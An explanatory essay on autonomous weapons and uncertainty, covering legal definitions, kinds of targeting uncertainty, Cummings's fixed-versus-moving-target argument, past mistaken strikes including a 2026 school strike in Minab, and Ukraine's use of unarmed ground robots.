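# Autonomous weapons and uncertainty: where full autonomy is unsafe and where it may be acceptable

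## What an autonomous weapon is and what it can be uncertain about

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A person normally decides what kind of object it should look for, in what area and for how long. Sensors and software then determine which object it hits and when. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. The United States fielded the Patriot air-defence missile and a shipboard gun for close defence in the 1980s, according to Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Both weapons can fire at an incoming threat faster than any person. Newer kinds include loitering munitions, flying weapons that circle or search an area before they strike.

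Whoever activates an autonomous weapon accepts some uncertainty about what it will do. That uncertainty is small for a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea, but large for a drone that searches a town for trucks to attack, because the same truck may carry soldiers in the morning and refugees in the afternoon. Much of the disagreement over whether full autonomy is safe is about this kind of uncertainty.

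### Two definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force on it. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the 2012 version had "human operator" and the new text drops "human", but the change means little because the directive defines an operator as a person.

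The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law that protects people in war, uses nearly the same words as the American definition but also describes how the weapon works. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a generalized target profile. This profile is the pattern of readings that the weapon treats as a target, such as a shape, a heat signature, a speed and direction, or a radar emission. The ICRC also points out, as the American definition does not, that the user therefore doesn't choose, and probably will not know, which particular object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where.

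The ICRC and the U.S. Department of Defense differ most clearly on mines. The ICRC counts a mine that explodes under a footstep as a rudimentary autonomous weapon. The Department excludes mines from its directive, along with unarmed vehicles and cyber capabilities.

The two texts also differ on groups of targets. The American directive has a separate class of semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. The ICRC has no such class, though it excludes weapons that are autonomous only in other functions, such as navigation or locking on to a target that someone set in advance. So a missile that flies at one known formation and picks its own tank within it is semi-autonomous under the American text and arguably autonomous under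 the ICRC's. The 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case that is hard to classify even under the American definition. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is hard to say that a person selected what they hit.

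States agreed on a shared wording only in 2026, when a group of government experts that meets in Geneva adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. The wording resembles the American one, except that the weapon must be able to "identify" a target as well as select and engage it, and to do so in a way that causes loss of life. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes "identify" as one of the most debated issues of a 2025 session. The word matters because each added function can narrow the class of weapons covered, and one can doubt whether a pressure mine identifies anything. Under the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the group's December 2025 draft, a weapon still fits the description even if a human set the parameters of its target. A UN transcript of the September session records the same reading for a weapon that picks objects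 within a preset class.

In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call the American and ICRC approach the standard view and contrast it with a "demanding" view. The British Ministry of Defence took a demanding view for some years, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it declare that it owned no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood object that such a definition serves a political aim and excludes nearly everything the debate is about. They also find the standard view too broad for some purposes, because it includes landmines and missile interceptors. That breadth is useful for studying uncertainty, because the old and simple weapons have the longest record of mistakes.

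### Automated machines and autonomous functions

Neither definition requires artificial intelligence or any other sophisticated technology. Engineers often also distinguish automated systems from autonomous ones in a narrower sense. An automated system applies fixed rules to clear inputs, as when a mine detonates because the weight on its plate exceeds a set value. An autonomous system in this sense makes estimates from unclear inputs, as when software judges from a grainy infrared image that a warm shape under trees is probably a tank. The two kinds fail differently. A pressure mine measures weight quite reliably, but weight doesn't show whose foot is on the plate. The image software is used for the harder task of identifying the target, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

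Calling a whole machine autonomous is also misleading, because moving, searching, selecting and firing are separate functions, and designers can automate any of them alone. A drone may fly itself across a country and still wait for a person to choose the target. Another may need a pilot for most of its flight and steer itself only in the last seconds, onto a vehicle the pilot has marked. This is called terminal guidance. Neither drone is an autonomous weapon under the American or the ICRC definition, because a person selected the target. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, says the American categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how advanced the machine is.

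That role takes three forms. A person may approve each attack, which is called having a human "in the loop". A person may watch the machine act by itself and step in if it needs to be stopped, known as a human "on the loop" or supervised autonomy. Or a person may only activate the weapon, which leaves the human "out of the loop". The American directive counts the last two as autonomous, since a supervised weapon still attacks if the supervisor does nothing.

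The same hardware can be used in more than one of these forms. Just Security cites the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone and which Anduril has marketed with an operator on the loop. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, operators in the field still made the final decision on each target.

Supervision is useful only to the extent that the supervisor has the time and information to act. The ICRC (2019) called supervision and the ability to deactivate an absolute minimum, and added that the design must allow a person to intervene in time. Supervision also needs a working radio link, so nobody can supervise a weapon where communications are poor. Yet the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), by Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, lists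 the ability to work in such places among the military advantages of autonomous weapons.

### One engagement, from activation to impact

The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes an engagement as a sequence of actions that ends with an attack, which the military calls a "kill chain". Trumbull's article describes an imaginary weapon that can illustrate this sequence, an unmanned aircraft that loiters over a set area until it detects an enemy armoured vehicle, then dives into it and explodes.

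Before the aircraft takes off, engineers write the target profile as rules or train it from examples. The commander adopts this profile by choosing the weapon and target type, and also draws the search area on a map and sets how long the search may last. If nobody supervises the flight, these are the last human decisions about who is killed or what is destroyed.

After activation, the aircraft flies to its search area. The profile is not used during this flight, so navigation could fail badly without any error about targets. Once the search begins, the software uses the profile to select which of the many warm, moving or metallic objects below to examine more closely. It then measures how well the closer reading matches the profile, and designers have to set the threshold for a match. A stricter threshold reduces false matches, in which the weapon treats something that is not a valid target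 as one, but it also causes the weapon to miss more real tanks.

The weapon selects its target when the reading passes the threshold, and it does not then evaluate whether attacking this tank, here and now, is a good idea. During the dive, it uses the profile only to stay on the same object as it moves. If a family walks up to the vehicle during the dive, the weapon does not respond to them, because its profile describes only an armoured vehicle. If no reading passes the threshold within the time limit, the search ends, and a well-designed weapon returns, disarms or destroys itself.

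### What the law asks of the person who activates it

The law of war places its duties on people, and both the ICRC and Trumbull insist that a commander cannot hand those duties to a machine. The four rules that matter here are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the treaty but, as Trumbull notes, regards the rules of distinction and proportionality as binding customary law.

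Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Civilians may not be attacked unless, and only for as long as, they take a direct part in the fighting. Nor may anyone who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, military radars and warships are military objectives by nature. A hotel is one only while troops are staying in it, and a bridge may be one only when enemy forces are about to cross it.

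Proportionality forbids attacking even a valid target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires an attacker to do everything feasible to spare civilians, including verifying that the target is a military objective, choosing weapons and methods that reduce the harm, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military needs. In case of doubt, an attacker must presume that a person is a civilian, and that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not a military objective.

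The ICRC holds that the person activating an autonomous weapon must make certain beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and period of use, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Trumbull stresses that the law has never required certainty, only a reasonable and good-faith judgement on the information available, and that circumstances can also change while a long-range missile is in flight. The two positions are closer than they sound, since both depend on what a commander could reasonably foresee, but they lead to different advice. The ICRC wants treaty limits on targets, places and times, and a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. Trumbull wants designers to give operators controls that reduce uncertainty. The ICRC also holds that attackers cannot use an autonomous weapon's speed to argue that checking was impractical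 if they could feasibly have used another weapon that let a person intervene.

### Five kinds of uncertainty

Trumbull divides the uncertainty into two layers: how reliably the weapon identifies targets, and when and where it will strike. Dividing it into five kinds is more useful, because a different person or device can resolve each kind.

An autonomous weapon can be uncertain about **the object's identity**, such as whether it is a tank or a bus. Tests can measure how accurately the machine identifies objects, and a person watching can often do better with a good picture and enough time. The rate of wrongful attacks differs from the error rate in a test because it also depends on how many of each object the weapon encounters. Trumbull supposes that the imaginary aircraft recognises 99 per cent of armoured vehicles and mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If it passes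 over *a* armoured vehicles and *b* buses, the false share of its matches is 0.10*b* / (0.99*a* + 0.10*b*). About half of all matches are buses if the area contains ten armoured vehicles and a hundred buses, and none are if it contains no buses.

The commander can therefore do a great deal before launch without improving the software. Trumbull suggests flying at night, when buses are empty, and keeping the aircraft away from schools, where buses park. These measures work as long as local habits hold, but would fail during a night-time evacuation by bus. A more durable remedy is to target only things that don't resemble anything civilian. The ICRC contrasts a target profile for a type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with one for a type of utility truck that soldiers have taken over but fleeing civilians may also be driving.

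A weapon can identify an object or person correctly and still be uncertain about their **legal status**. A commander can largely settle the status of a tank or an air-defence radar before launch, because it stays military from one hour to the next. Nobody can do this for a requisitioned truck, which is a military object only while it is in military use. The status of people is even harder to settle. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look, in sensor readings, much like one who is about to shoulder a weapon, and the ICRC doubts that any machine can reliably tell them apart. A human observer has a better chance, but not always a good one. In another ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if the motive is personal gain, but is a lawful target during the theft if the motive is to help the enemy. Cameras can't show motive, so both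 a machine and a human observer may be unable to resolve the doubt.

**Who is nearby.** Trumbull imagines a weapon that searches a hundred square miles for 24 hours. It may find its target, a tank, in an open field or in a crowded street. Attacking the tank would be lawful in the field but perhaps grossly disproportionate in the street. Before launch, a commander can be sure no civilians will be nearby only by choosing an area without them or keeping them out with barriers. A smaller warhead limits the damage but doesn't make it any clearer who is there. The weapon can help only if its designers give it a way to detect bystanders, which a target profile does not provide. Someone watching a video feed can stop the attack if they see people in the street, but they cannot see people inside the house next to it.

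**When and where the strike will fall.** This uncertainty is part of the definition, because a user who knew the exact object, place and moment would hardly need the weapon to select anything. Before launch, a commander can only limit it by restricting the weapon to a smaller area and a shorter time. The ICRC observed that the problem grows as the weapon is free to act over a wider area and a longer period. The target, time and place are settled when the weapon finds a match, and a supervisor learns them then, with perhaps a few seconds left to object. Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the others. It may be harmless not to know which of twenty tanks in an empty desert will be hit, or at what hour.

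**How the system behaves in unfamiliar conditions.** Tests before launch reduce this uncertainty for the conditions that testers anticipated. The U.S. Department of Defense lists coding errors, jamming, decoys, false signals and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure, and an enemy will try to produce several of these at once. The weapon can't reliably detect the problem itself, because image software can report a strong match for an object unlike anything in its training. A supervisor may notice strange behavior if it appears before the strike. Some of this uncertainty can't be settled in advance, and it grows if the weapon keeps learning after activation, because the system in use is then no longer quite the one that passed the tests. The ICRC considers weapons that keep learning likely to be indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful everywhere. Lundgren and Wood,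 who take no side on whether autonomous weapons are permissible, think that systems able to rewrite themselves in use almost certainly could not undergo the testing that lawful fielding requires.

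## Fixed and moving targets: three mistaken strikes and the argument from uncertainty

An attacker can usually settle more doubts in advance about a building than about a helicopter. Missy Cummings drew on this difference in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) to argue that a machine may attack a target that people have mapped and approved beforehand, but should not choose moving targets until someone has shown that it does so better than people. Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, was then a professor of robotics at Duke University. Her two main examples are accidents in which people made the decisions.

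### Two accidents from the 1990s

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a GPS-guided American bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than twenty other people. The US Air Force had meant to destroy a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and reviewers failed to catch the error.

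The other accident happened over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994. American fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone to stop Iraqi attacks on Kurds. Two US Army Black Hawk helicopters entered the zone carrying American, French, British and Turkish commanders and some Kurdish personnel. The pilots of two F-15 fighters took them for Iraqi Hind helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One person on the American radar aircraft supporting the patrol had given the helicopters permission to enter, but the controller talking to the fighters from the same aircraft didn't know. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that helped cause the accident.

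Cummings treats the embassy strike as a case that should have had low uncertainty and the helicopter strike as a case of high uncertainty. The warehouse was a fixed target, and the planners had time to check a second map. The fighter pilots had to identify moving aircraft quickly, and someone else knew the fact they needed. But "low uncertainty" here means only that people could easily have found out the truth, which nobody did in the Belgrade case.

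### What Cummings would hand to a machine

Teams of analysts and weapons specialists usually plan an attack on a fixed target days or weeks ahead, and a senior official approves it after consulting lawyers. Cummings writes in Technology and Society that the pilot mainly has to carry the weapon to its release point. A pilot who sees civilians in the area may call off the attack, but has to decide while flying the aircraft and watching for enemy missiles. Cummings doubts that this is meaningful control. Some weapons send back pictures until impact, which gives a person a few moments to steer them away from a wrong target, but that person is also rushed.

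The Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires from ships, does the pilot's share of this work. It can fly more than a thousand miles and strike within metres of its aim point. It navigates partly by matching the ground below against stored digital images, using computer vision without machine learning. Cummings rates this method as highly reliable. In 2019 each missile cost about a million dollars, and planning a mission took a lot of time and labour. Cummings claims that weapons like this make mistakes against buildings, bridges and other well-mapped targets only when a person enters the wrong data or picks the wrong target.

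A Tomahawk sent to a chosen building is not an autonomous weapon as the ICRC and the US Department of Defense define the term, because a person selected the target. Cummings uses "autonomous" more loosely. This half of her argument therefore supports letting a machine carry out an attack that people have already decided on, but it is not evidence that a machine can choose targets well, even among buildings.

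The other half concerns weapons that would choose their own targets. Cummings thought the 2019 software for this was deeply flawed. She reproduces an experiment in which a deep-learning program labelled a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in their normal positions but failed when they were at odd angles. A bus lying on its side, though rare on a road, is quite ordinary in a war. By then the US military had spent at least two decades on software to recognise moving targets, and that software still produced many false matches.

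Cummings doesn't think people do this well either. Under time pressure they overlook relevant information, and even an attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react, which is why armed forces let defensive weapons fire at incoming rockets on their own. She would therefore require an offensive weapon to prove significantly better than people in similar circumstances, both at identifying the target and at responding to unexpected events within the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force. If a weapon ever met that standard, she thinks armed forces would be obliged to use it. She regarded certifying such a weapon as an unsolved problem.

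### Skill, rules, knowledge and expertise

The argument rests on a more general account of which work suits machines. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, Cummings (2017) added expertise and uncertainty to a 1983 scheme by Jens Rasmussen that sorts human behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge. Her examples come mostly from flying.

Holding an aircraft level is a **skill**. The pilot reads the instruments, sees that the aircraft has drifted and corrects it within seconds. An autopilot does the same with equations, repeatedly measuring the gap between the actual and intended state and correcting it. Responding to a fire light relies on **rules**. The pilot first steadies the aircraft, then looks up the procedure and follows it. A computer can often follow the procedure too, because it is a series of if-then steps.

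**Knowledge** is needed when no procedure fits. In 2009 US Airways Flight 1549 hit birds shortly after leaving New York and lost power in both engines. The captain had to imagine what would happen under each option, from that height in that aircraft. He chose to land on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. **Expertise** is the ability to make such judgements quickly and well without comparing every option. Cummings considers it the hardest of the four for a computer to reproduce.

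Uncertainty shifts work from the machine to the human because it removes what the simpler behaviours depend on. A feedback loop works only if the sensors measure what matters, and a rule works only if the machine can tell that the rule applies. When readings are missing or ambiguous, or when two rules seem to fit, somebody has to form a general picture from a few particulars, and software at the time could take account only of factors its designers had thought of. Cummings (2018) offered the scheme in *Informing Autonomous System Design* to help people from different technical backgrounds divide work between machines and operators.

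One mission can involve all four. Flying to a set of coordinates takes skill and rules. Finding out whether a warehouse stands there takes knowledge, and a Tomahawk doesn't check. The scheme shows where machines are weak better than it shows where people are strong. The Black Hawk accident happened at the level of uncertainty where the scheme assigns the work to people, and the people failed. Giving a decision to a person helps only if that person has the time and the facts to make it.

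Civilian machines raise the same question. Cummings compares a drone's navigation with a car's. The drone needs a map of routes, obstacles and no-fly zones, a satellite position and a radar, and there is little in the sky to hit. The car also follows rules, but it faces far more uncertainty because it has to track every nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian and predict where each will be a few seconds later. In medicine, a pump that delivers a drug at a set rate does a skill-based job, while a doctor working out why a patient is getting worse may have no rule to follow. Cummings writes that engineers did not know how to prove, before putting them to use, that surgical robots, driverless cars and weapons were better than people.

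The civilian cases are easier in some respects. A car that can no longer track its surroundings can often slow down or stop, and a doctor can often order another test. A weapon that is already diving has less time to wait, and the enemy is trying to fool it. Hospitals and road authorities also tend to find out about their mistakes, whereas an armed force may never learn who was in the vehicle it hit.

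### When to check first

A doctor deciding whether to order another test and a commander deciding whether to take another look at a target have a similar choice to make. Let *p* be the probability that the target is right, *H* the harm if it is wrong, and *L* the expected loss from waiting, all measured on the same scale. An immediate attack carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H* from mistakes. Checking first costs *L*, and if the check settles the doubt, no mistaken attack follows. So checking first is better when

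(1 − *p*)*H* > *L*.

Suppose *p* = 0.95 and *H* = 100. The expected harm of attacking at once is 0.05 × 100 = 5. If the harm from waiting is 1, because the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, the commander should check. If it is 50, because the target looks like a missile about to hit a ship, the commander should not wait.

Dividing both sides by *H* gives 1 − *p* > *L*/*H*. The ratio *L*/*H* is the chance of error at which checking first and attacking immediately have the same expected loss. It is a first approximation to a **tolerable error rate**, the highest rate of mistaken attacks acceptable in a given mission. In the example, it is 1 per cent when the loss from waiting is 1 and 50 per cent when the loss is 50. The same system, wrong in 5 per cent of its attacks, would therefore exceed the tolerable rate in the first mission but not in the second.

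Hardly anyone would call a 50 per cent error rate tolerable. The rule allows one that high because it compares only two options and leaves out holding fire. If destroying a real target is worth *V*, attacking beats doing nothing only when *pV* > (1 − *p*)*H*. At *p* = 0.5 and *H* = 100, *V* has to be more than 100. A tolerable error rate has to pass this second test as well. An error rate also means little without the number of attacks. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 war with Iran and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). At a hypothetical error rate of one in a hundred, 130 of that month's strikes would have been mistaken.

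For the same reason, Cummings's comparison with people is not enough by itself. A machine could easily do better than the crews over Iraq in 1994 and still be wrong far more often than is acceptable for the mission.

The rule assumes that checking settles the doubt, which is often false. If a check catches only a fraction *d* of mistakes and never stops a valid attack, checking first is better when *d*(1 − *p*)*H* > *L*. In the example, where the loss is 1, checking first is better if the check catches half the mistakes, which prevents an expected harm of 2.5, but not if it catches only a tenth, which prevents 0.5.

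The value of *d* depends most on whether the check brings in new information. Three reviewers who each independently catch half the errors will let an eighth of the errors through, but if all three read the same outdated record, nearly all the errors will remain.

The law of war imposes duties that this sum leaves out. Commanders must verify a target even if they calculate that skipping the check is better, and the presumption that protects a school or a house in case of doubt still applies when *p* is 0.95. No military advantage makes a civilian object a lawful target, although in the sum a large enough *L* can outweigh any *H*. The attacker also supplies all the numbers, and may well undervalue harm to strangers. The sum is still useful for sorting missions. *L* is large and *H* is often small when the target is a missile over open sea. For a strike on a building, planners should nearly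 always check, because *H* can be enormous and *L* is usually small.

### Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk and describes three impacts in rapid succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into an inner prayer room and phoned their parents before the second missile hit that room.

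A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Iranian state media put the total at 182, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026).

The building had once belonged to an adjacent naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images analysed by the Washington Post show a wall around the school from 2015 and separate entrances by early 2016 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to American commands, still listed the building as part of the base. The agency's main target database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but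 recorded it in a tool that was not linked to that database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Kaine (2026), a US senator, asked why the school had stayed on the list for years after that warning.

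The mistake resembles the one in Belgrade in 1999, but there the bomb hit the wrong building, while in 2026 the missiles apparently hit the building the planners intended and the planners were wrong about what it was. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the UN mission concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building itself, and rejected the idea that a missile aimed at the base had strayed. A precise missile removes doubt about where the warhead will land, but not about who is in the building.

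Human approval did not help, because the people approving the target relied on the same old information. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that without comparing recent satellite pictures with older ones, reviewers had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Their *d* was close to zero. Commanders did have a more general warning. Egypt Independent relates that, according to CNN's sources, databases flagged intelligence on potential Iranian targets as severely out of date, and senior commanders bypassed the flags for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

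The planners had time to check the target. They had drawn up the target list before the war, and an analyst could have compared the pictures at any time in the preceding years without giving up surprise. Delay on the opening day is a real disadvantage, because an attacker loses surprise once the first bombs fall, but this check could have been finished long before then. Suppose that the planners had been 99 per cent sure of the target, and that the building would hold 150 people if they were wrong. The expected harm would still have been one and a half deaths, while the check would have taken a little of an analyst's time.

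### What is established and what is disputed

The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November 2026, O'Connor reports. It opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to an unnamed official cited by Michigan Public (2026). President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was unsure, and then promised to accept the Pentagon's results, according to KTNV. In May the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold the findings until after the November elections.

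So the account of the causes depends mostly on unnamed officials. The part about the building is better supported, since commercial satellite images show the wall and the playground. American responsibility is also well supported, because munitions experts matched the fragments to a Tomahawk and no other country in the war is known to operate that missile.

The UN mission went further in September and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission is a panel of experts that the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Its finding is not a court judgment. The investigators concluded that American forces had acted recklessly, according to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). In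 an earlier legal analysis in Just Security, a war-crimes prosecution was considered unlikely because the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school.

The disagreement over whether the strike was a war crime does not affect the duty to check the target. According to Just Security's analysis, it is hard to see how planners had done "everything feasible" when they used years-old data on a fixed site whose new use was visible in unclassified images. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. But American practice allows for reasonable, good-faith mistakes, so much depends on whether it was reasonable to trust the database.

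Accounts also conflict over the part that AI played. Central Command used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude model ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) describes Claude as helping to identify points of interest and not directly creating targets. Officials told the Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. By September, reports on the unreleased inquiry, such as International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), attributed the error partly to reliance on Maven, old intelligence, and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

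A Chinese summary of the American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), helps to reconcile these accounts. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, but a Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it. These reports describe people relying on the software for a check that Palantir says was not its responsibility, and none describes software mistaking an image of a school for a naval base. Platforms of this type can flag the age of data and prompt further verification, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, so if old data did go in unflagged, somebody could have prevented it.

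### How the argument stands in 2026

The Minab strike is consistent with Cummings's claim about the Tomahawk. She wrote that such weapons fail when people pick the wrong target, and a pilot with the same coordinates would quite possibly have bombed the same school. But the strike does undermine the inference that a target is certain because it is fixed. A fixed target has low uncertainty only if somebody has recently confirmed what it is, using a source other than the list it came from.

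Her remark that accountability is clear when people choose the target is less well supported. Egypt Independent reports that a US official told CNN the failures behind the strike went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That makes it hard to say which person should have known.

Automation might do more good here by checking targets than by producing them faster. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from assumptions nobody had challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public maps and send any mismatch to a person. That would raise *d* and add very little delay.

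Cummings imagined a future missile that detects a child in the last seconds of its flight and diverts to a less harmful spot. A function that can only call off an attack needs much less proof that it works than one that can start an attack, because a false alarm usually means a wasted missile or a missed target. At Minab the children were indoors, so such a missile would have had to recognise the school from its playground and painted walls.

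Several of her statements about technology are out of date. She wrote in 2019 that nobody was using offensive autonomous weapons on changing battlefields, but drones that can pick their own targets have since reached the front in Ukraine. She also described finding targets as work for people. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven in the Iran campaign to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons, although commanders still decide what to strike. Her 2017 paper said computers could not do knowledge-based reasoning, but current AI models routinely solve problems for which nobody gave them a rule. The same paper cited image software that was right 60 to 70 per cent of the time when choosing among 1,000 kinds of object, a figure from 2014 that is no guide to present systems.

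Her demand that a machine first outperform people holds up better, but the comparison has to be made under specific conditions. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are two years old, so newer software may well have closed the gap, and they measure image analysis, not the performance of a weapon in flight. The drop in bad weather is more useful, because a system might beat analysts on a clear day and lose to them in fog, and a commander deciding in fog could not tell this from a single average.

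In all three cases, the people who decided to strike were missing a fact, so better reasoning would not have been enough. Over Iraq, a controller on the pilots' own side knew whose helicopters they were. In the Minab case, an analyst had written down the missing fact seven years before the strike. A much more capable machine in the cockpit of an F-15 would also have had to guess about the helicopters, unless someone had connected it to that controller.

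## Supply, evacuation and scouting vehicles, and aircraft that fly themselves

Armed forces now use many machines that move by themselves, or with little help, but do not choose whom to attack. None of these is an autonomous weapon as the ICRC or the US Department of Defense defines one. A force can use them despite a great deal of uncertainty because a navigation mistake usually destroys only the vehicle, whereas a mistake about a target can kill people. This changes if the machine carries a person or a gun.

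### Ground robots in Ukraine

Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, where small drones watch and attack whatever moves near the front. Trucks cannot safely reach the forward positions, so Ukrainian units use small robots to carry ammunition, water and food over the last stretch and to bring back the wounded. *Robots at work* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026) counts 7,511 of these missions in January 2026 and more than 25,000 in August. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) puts the October figure above 30,000.

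People steer most of these robots by video. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, writes that most models described as autonomous only follow a preset path or avoid simple obstacles, and operators still make the important decisions. The head of one manufacturer, Ark Robotics, estimates that at most 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Ukraine's mission counts are therefore good evidence that an army can use unarmed vehicles it expects to lose, but weak evidence that software can drive them.

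The Lancer is an American all-terrain vehicle with self-driving software. Its maker, Forterra (2026), sent 105 of them to Ukraine and reports more than 1,100 missions, 2,500 miles and 52 casualty evacuations, with an average of a little over two miles and about 700 pounds of load per mission. But soldiers have mainly driven the Lancers by remote control in combat zones because the software cannot yet recognise unexpected enemy forces and react to them, according to The Next Web's *Over 100 US-built autonomous ATVs have been fighting in Ukraine* (2026).

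A newer Ukrainian system may do more of the driving. According to *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026), the manufacturer Tencore says its AI kit drove ground robots along a 17-hour route at the front and calls this the first operation of its kind in the world. In an interview published in November, the company had said only that its first combat mission was "maybe" the world's first. A single trip shows that such a drive is possible but doesn't show how often one would succeed.

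Remote control fails when the operator loses the link to the robot. Bidochko writes that supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through the most dangerous ground and that robots usually travel at no more than 15 kilometres an hour, so an operator may need hours of unbroken contact. Crews switch between radio, Starlink satellite links, fibre-optic cable and relay drones. Since mid-2026 Russia has used dedicated jammers against the Starlink frequencies. Losing the video feed can leave a robot stranded in a crater or on an open road.

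Some developers want software to take over only when the link is lost. TechUkraine's *Lanka Robotics* describes a camera-based module that lets a robot drive about 100 metres with no link and no satellite position, either staying on course or turning back. That is far enough to pass a line of trees where the signal drops, but it is less than 1 per cent of a 15-kilometre route.

### What a lost robot costs

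Tencore's chief executive said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day. An officer cited in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* said that in some conditions the robots fail to arrive four times out of five.

Such a failure rate would disqualify almost any weapon, but it can be tolerable for a supply run. Suppose each robot has a probability *q* of arriving, and the unit keeps sending robots until one does. The expected number of failures before the first success is (1 − *q*)/*q*, which is four when *q* = 0.2. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) gives a price of $10,000 to $30,000 per ground robot. If every failure destroyed a robot, each delivery would cost, on average, $40,000 to $120,000 in lost vehicles. That is a lot for a load of water, but the alternative may be to send soldiers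 along the same road.

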